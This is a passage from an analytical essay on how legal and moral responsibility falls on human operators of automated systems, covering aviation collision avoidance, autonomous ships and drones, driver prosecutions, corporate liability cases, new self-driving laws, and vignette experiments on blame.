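| 43 s | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 s | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 s | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide, both descending |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Boeing's crew had obeyed TCAS, and the Tupolev's crew had obeyed the controller. The controller couldn't see the TCAS commands on his screen, so he didn't know he was contradicting one.

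The Tupolev's crew had final authority and working controls, and at least one of them pointed out that TCAS required a climb, but they didn't know which instruction took priority. BFU found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS as a safeguard. A similar conflict had arisen in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. About 100 people were hurt in the violent manoeuvre.

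Since 2003, ICAO's operating procedures have required pilots to follow a TCAS command immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The ICAO rules are less direct: they define the system as one that provides "advice to the pilot", and keep the pilot in command responsible for whatever manoeuvre will best avoid a collision. A 2006 amendment rearranged the text to emphasise that responsibility.

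The pilot is therefore legally responsible for avoiding the collision but has almost no choice about how. A pilot who always complied with TCAS would score zero on the measure of causal responsibility described earlier. That score is probably right, because TCAS works by letting each crew rely on the other to follow the system's commands. If either crew uses its own judgement, however skilled, both aircraft may climb or both may descend.

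The pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre promptly, and she can refuse it if it would stall the aircraft or take it into a hillside. On some newer Airbuses the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, so all she can do is refuse it. This is a real power, but most pilots will never have reason to use it.

A Swiss court looked beyond the people at the controls and in 2007 convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide over how the company had staffed and run the centre that night. A man who had lost his family in the collision had killed the controller, the most immediate person to blame, in 2004.

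### A landing without the pilot

Some small aircraft can now land with nobody flying them. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, starts when a passenger presses a button after the pilot collapses, or automatically if the pilot seems unresponsive. It picks an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, broadcasts the landing plan by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

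Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, in a situation its designers probably didn't have in mind. A Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, lost cabin pressure with two pilots and no passengers on board. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland switched itself on, broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

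The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that neither pilot was incapacitated. It said they had decided to leave the system on because they were in icy cloud over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed, and that they were ready to take over if the system made a mistake. If that account is right, they were using their final authority to let the system land the plane. The radio message isn't evidence of this, since it would have been the same if they had been unconscious.

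An unconscious pilot is in charge in name only. Under the US rule she remains the pilot in command and "directly responsible" unless somebody else takes over, and a passenger who presses the button to start an automatic landing would not really count as a pilot. It would be unreasonable to blame the unconscious pilot if the system landed badly. Any blame would have to fall on the people who designed, approved or maintained the system, or on the pilot for deciding to fly if she knew she was ill.

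### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On ships, automation has mostly affected what the master knows rather than his authority. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with about 1,500 people on board. Soon after departure, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading, and indicated this only with a one-second alarm and a few small letters on its display. The autopilot kept steering by the estimate. Wind and current pushed the ship sideways, and about 34 hours after leaving port it ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off course.

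The officers regularly checked their position by comparing the GPS receiver with a display that got its position from the same receiver. A separate radio navigation set was working and would have exposed the error. As the ship neared the coast, one officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one, but it was a different buoy. The next officer couldn't find the second buoy on the route, but when the master asked about it, the officer said he had seen it.

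Nobody had restricted the master, and for more than a day he could have corrected the course with a single order. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the officers' excessive reliance on the automation, but also the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on several signs of trouble. Stronger legal authority would not have helped the master, because he had asked a sensible question and received a false answer.

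Later requirements deal with part of this problem. *MGN 610* (2020), guidance from the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, allows ships to use a radar with built-in charts as the back-up for their electronic charts, provided the radar gets its position from a different satellite receiver. On the *Royal Majesty*, a second receiver with its own antenna would have shown that something was wrong. Both receivers can still be wrong if someone jams or fakes the satellite signals.

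Ships also carry a watch alarm, which sounds on the bridge unless the officer regularly resets it. If nobody responds, it alerts the master or another officer in their quarters. Some versions reset themselves when they detect movement, and the MCA warns that a revolving fan, or ribbons tied to an air-conditioning grille, can keep these quiet. The alarm addresses Bainbridge's worry about who will notice when the operator doesn't, but it can only detect that somebody is there, so it probably wouldn't have helped on the *Royal Majesty*, where the officers were awake and busy.

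### Ships with nobody aboard

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) announced the MASS Code, the first global code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but isn't binding. IMO plans to adopt a compulsory version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), IMO had been working on the subject since 2018.

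Each ship must still have a master, who keeps overall responsibility "at all times", even if not on board. A master on shore would typically work from a remote operations centre, connected to the ship by a data link. If the link fails, he remains responsible for a ship that he can't command. He can decide beforehand what the ship should do when it loses contact, and most of his control then lies in that decision.

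Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, found a contradiction in an advanced draft of the code. The draft defines autonomous ships by functions that run without human involvement, but it also requires human oversight and control. She doubts whether any function could be fully autonomous under these rules.

The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because a ship can steer itself for a week while a master on shore watches and can intervene. This is ordinary on-the-loop supervision. The contradiction becomes serious if the ship needs a decision faster than a person on shore can make it. The master's oversight of that decision would then be a formality, but the code would still make the master responsible for it.

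Friedman also gives a legal reason for keeping a person involved. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats pollution as something humans do. If an autonomous ship spilled oil without human involvement, a lawyer could argue that the spill wasn't "pollution" in the treaty's sense, although states would still have a general duty to prevent pollution from ships. She suggests that keeping a person involved might solve this problem. A master kept for that purpose would make the treaty easier to apply, whether or not he could have stopped the spill.

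IMO's announcement doesn't settle whether one master may command several ships at once, though companies have a financial reason to want it. Suppose a master commands ten ships, each of which needs his full attention 5% of the time, at random. Whenever one ship needs him, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine does too. The real figure would probably be higher, because a storm or a network failure can affect many ships at once. A company could add deputies, but then whichever deputy is free would control the ship, and the master named on the papers may not know what happened until later.

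Moving the master ashore can also make it easier for the company to interfere with his decisions. SOLAS bars owners from restricting his decisions on safety, and distance makes it harder for them to try during an ocean voyage, but in an operations centre he may work beside a manager who wants the cargo delivered on time.

### Drones without pilots

Under the FAA's existing rules for small drones, a remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it, as in a crewed aircraft, and may fly only one drone at a time. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, for example to make deliveries or do farm work. These drones would largely fly themselves, and no individual flight would have a pilot in command.

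The company would be responsible instead. It would appoint an operations supervisor to oversee all its flights, and flight coordinators to monitor them and step in where the system allows it. One coordinator could monitor several drones. ICAO is taking a more traditional approach to international flights. Its recent amendments provide for remote pilot licences, and more of its requirements for remotely piloted aircraft apply from 26 November 2026.

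The FAA's proposal matches responsibility with control better than the MASS Code does. If software chooses the route and avoids other aircraft, the company that selected the software and set its limits has more influence over whether an aircraft crashes than an employee monitoring forty of them on a map. Naming that employee as pilot in command would have given every flight a pilot in name only.

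But the proposal also gives up the pilot in command's power to refuse to fly, which has legal force because she has final authority. A flight coordinator who thinks the wind is too strong can ground the drones only if the company gives her that right. The operations supervisor could also become a convenient person to blame, since she would be responsible for thousands of flights that nobody could follow individually. She would have real control only if she could change the software, the staffing and the weather limits.

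### Prosecuting the master

A ship's master can go to prison because of their responsibility for the ship. In November 2002 a storm damaged the tanker *Prestige* off north-western Spain. The Spanish authorities refused to let it shelter near the coast and had it towed out to sea, where it broke in two and sank six days after it was first damaged. More than 60,000 tonnes of oil escaped.

The Spanish authorities arrested the master, Apostolos Mangouras, as soon as he came ashore. He spent 83 days in custody until the ship's insurer paid bail of €3 million. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the sum was far beyond his means, but in 2010 its judges ruled against him by ten votes to seven, partly because of the scale of the damage.

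In 2013 a Spanish court acquitted Mangouras of damaging the environment and convicted him only of disobeying the authorities, because he had delayed accepting a tow. It also acquitted the official involved in the decision to send the ship away from the coast. In 2016 the Supreme Court dropped Mangouras's conviction for disobedience, convicted him of recklessly damaging the environment and sentenced him to two years in prison.

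The *Prestige* case shows how a master's authority can shrink while his responsibility remains, though automation played no real part in the disaster. Once the tow began, the authorities and the salvage company largely determined where the ship went. The Supreme Court relied heavily on the master's earlier conduct, including his decision to sail an ageing tanker he knew to be in poor condition. If it had instead blamed him for the ship's route after the tow began, he would have been close to an operator in name only.

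The master did have authority over whether to sail. It is less clear how freely he could use it, because a master who refuses to sail may lose the job to someone who will, as CHIRP's reporter described. The conviction was reasonable if he could have refused and kept working. Otherwise, the court punished him for failing to use a right he had in law but could hardly use in practice, and the people who could have kept the ship in port were its owner and the inspectors who had passed it.

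In March 2025 the IMO's Legal Committee adopted guidelines, drawn up with the International Labour Organization, on the fair treatment of seafarers detained on suspicion of a crime. Under the guidelines, states should respect due process and give detained seafarers access to lawyers, interpreters and consular help, and shipowners should keep paying them. The guidelines aren't binding, but they could make detention less harsh for the next master in Mangouras's position. They don't change how courts decide what a master could have prevented.

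Moving masters ashore may change who gets arrested. Police can take a conventional master off the ship when it reaches port. A remote master may be in another country, beyond their immediate reach, while a few technicians or maintenance staff remain on board. Those staff would be the nearest people to detain, although they would have even less control over the voyage than Mangouras had over the tow.

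## Who was held liable, and laws that move liability

Court records of lawsuits and prison sentences only partly support the claim that operators absorb the blame for automated systems. Much depends on whether the case is civil or criminal.

When an injured person claims money in a civil case, the person at the controls seldom pays all of it, because her employer is normally liable for her negligence at work and an insurer usually covers her liability on the road. If she is convicted of a crime, though, nobody else can serve her sentence or take over her criminal record. Prosecutors can charge companies too, but it is often harder to prove that an organisation caused a particular death than that a driver did.

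### Lawsuits over aircraft autopilots

Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, traced US lawsuits over autopilots back to the 1950s. They concluded that courts fitted autopilots into existing law without much trouble and that liability stayed with pilots and, through them, airlines. They called the operator a "liability sponge".

In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a faulty autopilot threw an airliner into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger. The jury cleared the airline. An appeal court reversed the decision because the airline had to prove that it could not have known about the cause or prevented it, so the company, rather than the pilot, bore the risk of an unexplained fault.

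In two other cases, courts found pilots negligent for not using the autopilot. One had flown into the turbulence behind a large jet, and the other into cloud. Both were flying by hand, so they had the control that a nominal operator lacks.

*Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962) fits the theory better. An airliner had flown into a mountain, and the plaintiffs argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot by accident because the switch had no guard. They lost their case against Bendix, the autopilot's maker, because its manual warned that this could happen. The court treated the warning as a kind of guard, even though Bendix could have fitted a real one.

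Manufacturers sometimes lose, but two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs hardly ever beat autopilot manufacturers. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*, an appeal court upheld a verdict against the aircraft's maker because there was enough evidence that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned when the pilot needed to disengage it. Elish and Hwang think such evidence is rare because crashes tend to destroy it.

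These are only a handful of cases, and Elish and Hwang call the early ones "mixed". In most of them, holding the pilot responsible meant that an airline paid or that the injured person's claim against someone else failed. They provide little evidence about whether pilots were personally ruined.

### Two drivers in the criminal courts

Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family less than two weeks after its test car killed her in Tempe, and didn't disclose the terms. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, and gave little explanation. A grand jury charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

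A commentary in Predictive Analytics World questions whether it was right to hold Vasquez alone accountable. She was the only criminal defendant, although Uber paid the victim's family. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to weigh her phone use against Uber's decision to switch off the braking system, or decide how long anyone could have stayed attentive in that job.

The second prosecution followed a crash in Gardena, California, in December 2019. *Preventing a collision with the future* (Hindin, 2022) describes how a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light at 74 mph and killed a couple in a Honda Civic. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, but did not charge Tesla. News reports called the case the first US felony prosecution of a driver using a widely sold system of this kind. Riad pleaded no contest, accepting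 a conviction without admitting guilt, and received two years' probation in 2023.

At an early hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel. The car's data showed that nobody braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad may therefore have been like the Volvo test drivers who held the wheel and still hit the obstacle. Because of his plea, no jury considered this either.

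In both cases, the driver was the only person convicted, and neither driver went to prison. The judges may have thought the drivers had limited control, or the sentences may reflect plea bargains, but two cases are too few to tell.

### A jury divides the fault

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

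Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, partly because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

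Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, the driver, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs, so he did not owe the remaining $86 million. The punitive damages raised Tesla's part to about three-quarters of the combined award.

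Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million, counting only Tesla's share of the compensation. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, filed a brief supporting Tesla.

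This verdict is a poor guide to what usually happens. Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023, and in 2024 it settled with the family of Walter Huang, who died in a 2018 crash, just before trial. A manufacturer can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the others, so verdicts are a biased sample of its liability. It can also misjudge which cases it will lose. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement in the Florida case and that dozens of similar cases are pending.

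### Air France 447 in court

The pilots of Air France 447 died in the crash, so the French courts could only try the companies. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reports that the judge found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France, but said that a probable link to the crash wasn't enough for a conviction. Both companies remained liable for compensation under civil law.

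On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both. The Cour d’appel de Paris, in *Les fautes retenues* (2026), found that Airbus had:

- failed to show crews a message explaining the fault
- not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident
- rated the loss of airspeed readings as less serious than it was
- been slow to warn airlines about earlier incidents.

The court found that Air France had trained its crews badly and made too little use of their reports of similar incidents. It held that each fault had certainly, though indirectly, contributed to the deaths, and it rejected the defence that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash.

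The claim of "certainty" is the weak point. The court thought a clearer message would have let the crew react properly, but one of the copilots had said within seconds that they had lost the speed readings. A message might still have sent them to the right procedure. The case against Air France's training looks stronger, since neither copilot had practised this failure at high altitude.

*Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (AFP, in Dawn, 2026) quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The court's summary of the faults is more restrained and doesn't claim that the pilots flew well. The president of the victims' association told Reuters that the ruling had "rehabilitated" the pilots.

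The Cour d'appel de Paris fined Airbus and Air France €225,000 each, the maximum. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) equates this with a few minutes of revenue. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, so the convictions aren't final. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that prosecutors argued against conviction at the first trial, but doesn't mention that they asked for one at the second.

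French law partly explains why companies were convicted here. Since 2000, a person who indirectly contributes to a death can be convicted only if the fault was serious or deliberate, but a company can be convicted for ordinary negligence. A manager who approved the poor training might therefore have escaped conviction for the same negligence for which the airline was convicted. A surviving pilot would have had less protection, because a court could have treated his actions as a direct cause of the deaths.

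### "The human decides" as a defence

A software supplier can use a human operator as a defence even if nobody prosecutes or sues that person. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants claim that Workday's screening tools disadvantaged people by race, age, sex and disability. Derek Mobley had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at employers that use Workday. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

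Workday's statement in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* is that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control. This claim helps the company in three ways:

1. If the employer's recruiter made the decision, Workday can say that discrimination law doesn't apply to it.
2. If the recruiter could have rejected an applicant anyway, the applicant can't easily prove that the software caused the rejection.
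3. If thousands of recruiters made separate decisions, applicants can't easily sue as a group, and few could afford to sue alone.

Early in the case, in July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the first argument and let the applicants proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), she was concerned that companies could otherwise escape liability by handing decisions to AI. Mobley had received one rejection at 1:50 am, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application.

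On 22 June 2026 she went further under California law, holding that a company in Workday's position is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Workday had argued that its liability had to depend on its customers'. So a supplier doesn't automatically escape liability when a recruiter makes the final click. But she was deciding only whether the conduct the applicants allege would, if it happened, break the law, and she hasn't found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

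Workday relied on the other two arguments in November 2026, when it asked the judge to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a small news site's summary of the filings, reports that over 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday says there is no evidence that its tools scored most of them. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. She will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

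The comparison between employers is weaker evidence than it seems. If 250 people apply for one job, 249 will be rejected whether or not software ranks them, and the dispute is about which ones. It would be more informative to compare similar applicants whom the software ranked differently, or the same employer's choices before and after it switched the feature on. If recruiters seldom opened the lowest-ranked applications, they had little influence over those rejections.

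In *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, Montgomery (2026) sees Workday's defence as the reverse of one that Air Canada tried in 2024. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. Montgomery argues that an institution will choose whichever account attributes the decision to someone or something else, and compares the recruiter to Elish's moral crumple zone.

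The comparison only partly works, because US courts generally don't hold individual recruiters personally liable under federal discrimination law. The recruiter's presence may protect Workday, the supplier, but Workday's defence would move liability to the employer rather than the recruiter.

### Laws that relieve the person at the wheel

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of *user-in-charge*, a person who is in a position to control a car but isn't controlling it. While an authorised self-driving feature is driving, the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives, but still has other duties, such as insuring it.

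The Act gives responsibility for the driving to an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer, which answers to a regulator. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. The regulator can fine these companies or withdraw their permission. Misleading the regulator about safety is a crime, and senior managers can also be held liable for it. An honest company whose car makes a mistake would mostly face regulatory penalties, whereas a human driver might be prosecuted for the same mistake.

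The immunity ends if the car prompts the user to take over and she hasn't done so by the end of a set period. The car must give her long enough to prepare and must cope safely if she does nothing. This partly meets a test that Elish proposed in MIT Technology Review, that regulators should consider whether the role given to a safety driver is reasonable. The Act became law in May 2024, but the government's target for having the full system working has been the second half of 2027, so the courts haven't tested the immunity.

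Germany gives the driver less protection. Under a 2017 law, someone who switches on an automated driving function is still legally the driver. She may turn her attention away from the road, but must take over without delay if the car signals her to or if it is obvious that she should. The car's registered keeper must compensate victims even if nobody was at fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries caused while the car was driving itself.

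A 2021 German law on driverless vehicles requires a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. She doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. Her main duties begin when it alerts her, and it must stop itself safely if necessary. This fits the evidence on vigilance much better than asking her to watch for a rare failure. But she can't respond to a danger the vehicle hasn't detected, so it would be unfair to blame her for one.

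Some manufacturers have offered to accept liability. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would do so whenever its cars were driving autonomously, and Mercedes-Benz has made a similar commitment for its Drive Pilot system, provided the driver meets her obligations. Such a promise may settle who pays, but a prosecutor can still charge the driver. These promises also don't cover the much more common systems that the driver has to supervise constantly.

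The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes it easier to claim from manufacturers. It treats software as a product, so a victim can claim for a defect in it without proving negligence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect once the victim has shown that one is likely. The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes a victim because somebody else's mistake contributed to the harm, though it may be able to recover part of the money from that person afterwards. Under this rule, the Florida plaintiffs could have collected the whole $129 million in compensation from Tesla. The directive wouldn't help Mobley, because it covers harms such as injury and property damage but not discrimination.

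### Ten seconds after the request

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 90 km/h while its owner reads. It signals her to take over because of roadworks ahead, and ten seconds later it hits a road worker. The car covers 250 metres in that time and needs 39 metres to stop under hard braking, so braking has to start within 8.4 seconds of the signal to prevent the collision. Most people in the takeover experiments would have managed this, but the slowest driver in an unhurried handover took about three times as long.

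| | She never touched the controls | She took over after six seconds and swerved into the worker |
|---|---|---|
| UK, once the Act is in force | Immune if the set period was longer than ten seconds; otherwise she could face a charge | No immunity for her own driving |
| Germany | A court decides whether she delayed; the keeper has to compensate the worker | She is liable as an ordinary driver unless she can show that she wasn't at fault |
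| United States | A jury may divide the fault | A jury may divide the fault, probably with a larger share for her |
| Worker's claim under the EU directive | The maker pays in full if the car was defective | The maker pays in full if the handover was defective and contributed to the crash |

Burke Robertson (2024) expects US courts to hold the automaker primarily liable when a driver can't retake control in time, though they might reduce its liability to account for the driver's share of the fault.

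The length of the set period could decide whether the British driver gets a criminal record. UN technical rules for such motorway systems normally make the car wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond before it starts to stop by itself. They also require it to brake for an imminent collision during that time, so a crash would suggest that the car had failed as well as the driver. US guidance for small aircraft allows much less time. It assumes that a pilot begins to correct an autopilot fault within three seconds of noticing it in cruise, and within one second on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies supporting either figure.

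A driver who responds to a takeover request may be worse off than one who doesn't. The BMW simulator experiment suggested that people tend to manoeuvre harshly just after taking over, yet in the UK a driver would lose her immunity as soon as she took the wheel. A manufacturer's promise to pay would probably lapse then too. A court could allow for this by asking how well a careful person would have driven four seconds after looking up from a book. German law requires the car to record the times of the takeover request and the takeover, but these don't show when the driver understood what was in front of her.

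## Experiments on whom people blame

Court cases differ in too many ways to show whether people generally blame the nearest human more than her control warrants. Psychologists test this with *vignettes*, short invented accounts of an accident. They write several versions that differ in one feature, such as whether a person or a computer was steering, and give each participant one version at random. If the groups assign different amounts of blame, the changed feature is probably the reason.

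The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Some ask participants to rate each party separately from 0 to 100, so a participant can blame everybody heavily. Others make participants divide a fixed total, so any blame they take off the machine has to go to somebody else.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) described cars that hit and killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a back-up driver, whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In the most important versions, one was a person and the other a machine. The main driver failed to swerve and the back-up failed to intervene. Participants rated each driver separately on a 100-point scale.

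| What participants read | Participants analysed | Extra blame on the human |
|---|---|---|
| Short scenario | 786 | 16.9 points |
| Short scenario, repeated | 382 | 17.5 points |
| Choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| Realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 points |
| Newspaper article, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The human got more blame every time, but in the largest and most representative sample the difference was only 2.6 points, with the human averaging about 69 and the machine about 67. Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient with carmakers when both drivers err, but such a small difference is weak support for that.

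Sharing the car with a machine also didn't clearly increase the blame on the human. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same research, gives the average blame scores for the first experiment. A person who failed to correct a machine scored 73, and a person who failed to correct another person scored 74. The machine's score as main driver varied much more, from 57 with a human back-up to 68 with a second machine. Participants blamed the machine less when its back-up was human, but that blame didn't shift to the human.

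Participants also put little blame on a human who had done nothing wrong. When a back-up machine steered a correctly driven car into a pedestrian, they gave the machine a blame score of 84 and the human driver 19. When a human back-up made the same mistake, they gave the human 87 and the machine 16.

So people don't automatically blame whoever is nearest. But a supervisor who fails to rescue the situation seems to have made a mistake, even if she had little chance of succeeding.

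### Does blame fall when control falls?

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of this. The 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time, then reached a situation its system didn't recognise and signalled the driver to take over immediately. She failed to, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, she had been watching the road, using the entertainment system or daydreaming.

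Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but their ratings of her ability had almost no effect on how responsible they held her. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to look at a screen. In the statistical model, responsibility ratings were about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer.

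Participants put most of the blame on the driver even when she had been paying full attention, and distraction added only about ten points. The effects of distraction on blame might cancel out, because it reduces a driver's ability but is also her own fault. However, that can't explain why participants mostly blamed the attentive driver.

Beckers and colleagues also argue that a driver's responsibility should be no higher than her ability to take control, and they compare the two ratings directly. This comparison is less convincing than the finding that blame hardly changed when ability did, because 40 points of ability and 40 points of responsibility aren't the same quantity.

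*In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), describes two similar experiments that use a hospital scenario. An AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. In the first experiment, 260 participants rated the responsibility of the nurse operating the system, the IT staff who designed it, the board that commissioned it and the system itself. Depending on the version, the nurse was in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop (with no part in the decision).

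Participants rated the nurse very similarly in the loop and on the loop. Both ratings differed from those for a nurse out of the loop by at least 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed considerably when the nurse was out of the loop, presumably because participants moved blame from the nurse to them. With about 87 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than 0.4 standard deviations between in the loop and on the loop, but that would still be small by comparison.

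The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it didn't, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but blamed the nurse just as much. The effect explains only about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board, although the abstract calls it pronounced.

In both the car and the hospital experiments, blame seems to depend more on authority than on control. Participants cared much more about whether somebody was in a position to intervene than about how likely she was to succeed.

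### How overseers judge themselves

*Don't blame me* (2026) found something similar in people who oversaw a system themselves. Its 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone, which ran into trouble ten times. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system disabled the actions it classified as unsafe, so some participants could choose from all six and others from only four, two or one.

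In the final emergency, the drone crashed whatever the participants did. Those with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the rest, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Their feeling was understandable, because they didn't know that no choice could have saved the drone. This result also means that an employer could make an overseer feel responsible by giving her a choice that makes no difference. The paper warns designers about this temptation.

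The AI system's help improved decisions only when it left participants a single action. Participants with two actions to choose from did no better than those with six. With this kind of support, an organisation may therefore find it hard to get both better decisions and an overseer who feels responsible.

According to the paper's abstract, participants' ratings of the AI system didn't change with the number of actions, but the detailed results include a significant difference between one action and six. Ratings of the system's developer didn't change. Participants were also judging themselves, and such judgements can differ from an observer's, as Douer and Meyer's experiment with pairs of students suggested.

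### When makers get more of the blame

In other experiments, people blame manufacturers more as cars become more automated. Pöllänen, Read and colleagues asked 396 Australians about a car that hits a pedestrian at an intersection (*Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 2020). Participants blamed the manufacturer and the government more for a partly automated car than for an ordinary one, and more still for a fully automated one. They blamed the person in the car significantly less only when it was fully automated and had no steering wheel or pedals.

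This seems to contradict the finding that people blame the driver, but the second experiment by Awad and colleagues produced both patterns at once. These are the average ratings when nobody swerved:

| Who was driving | Blame on the human | Blame on the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 76 | 36 |
| Human, with a machine as back-up | 73 | 49 |
| Machine, with a human as back-up | 70 | 60 |
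| Machine only | 33 | 76 |

People blame the manufacturer more with each increase in automation, but they blame the human hardly any less until she has no part in the driving. While she still does some of the driving, she gets the most blame.

The small drop from 76 to 70 is some of the best evidence that people blame supervisors more than their control warrants. Participants blamed the supervising driver almost as much as the one who was already steering, although the takeover experiments described earlier suggest that a supervising driver is much less able to avoid a sudden obstacle.

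People sometimes judge machines more harshly than humans. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compared autonomous and human-driven cars in otherwise identical accidents. Participants blamed the autonomous car more in five of the six scenarios, but blamed the human-driven car much more in the sixth. The machine and the human were in separate accidents in these comparisons. When they share the driving of one car, participants can excuse the machine because the human was supposed to be watching it.

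Some people blame the occupant even when the car does all the driving. In *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019), students could choose among six parties, including the manufacturer and the programmer, and 37.4% blamed the driver of a fully automated car. Some of this may reflect a reluctance to clear anyone completely. In the table above, the maker of an ordinary car scored 36 even though only the human had made a mistake.

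### Who else the participants can blame

Having the last chance to prevent the accident doesn't explain much of the difference in blame between humans and machines. Awad and Levine could check this because the human was the main driver in some versions and the back-up, with the last chance to act, in others. Being the back-up changed a driver's rating by less than seven points in every experiment, and not always in the same direction.

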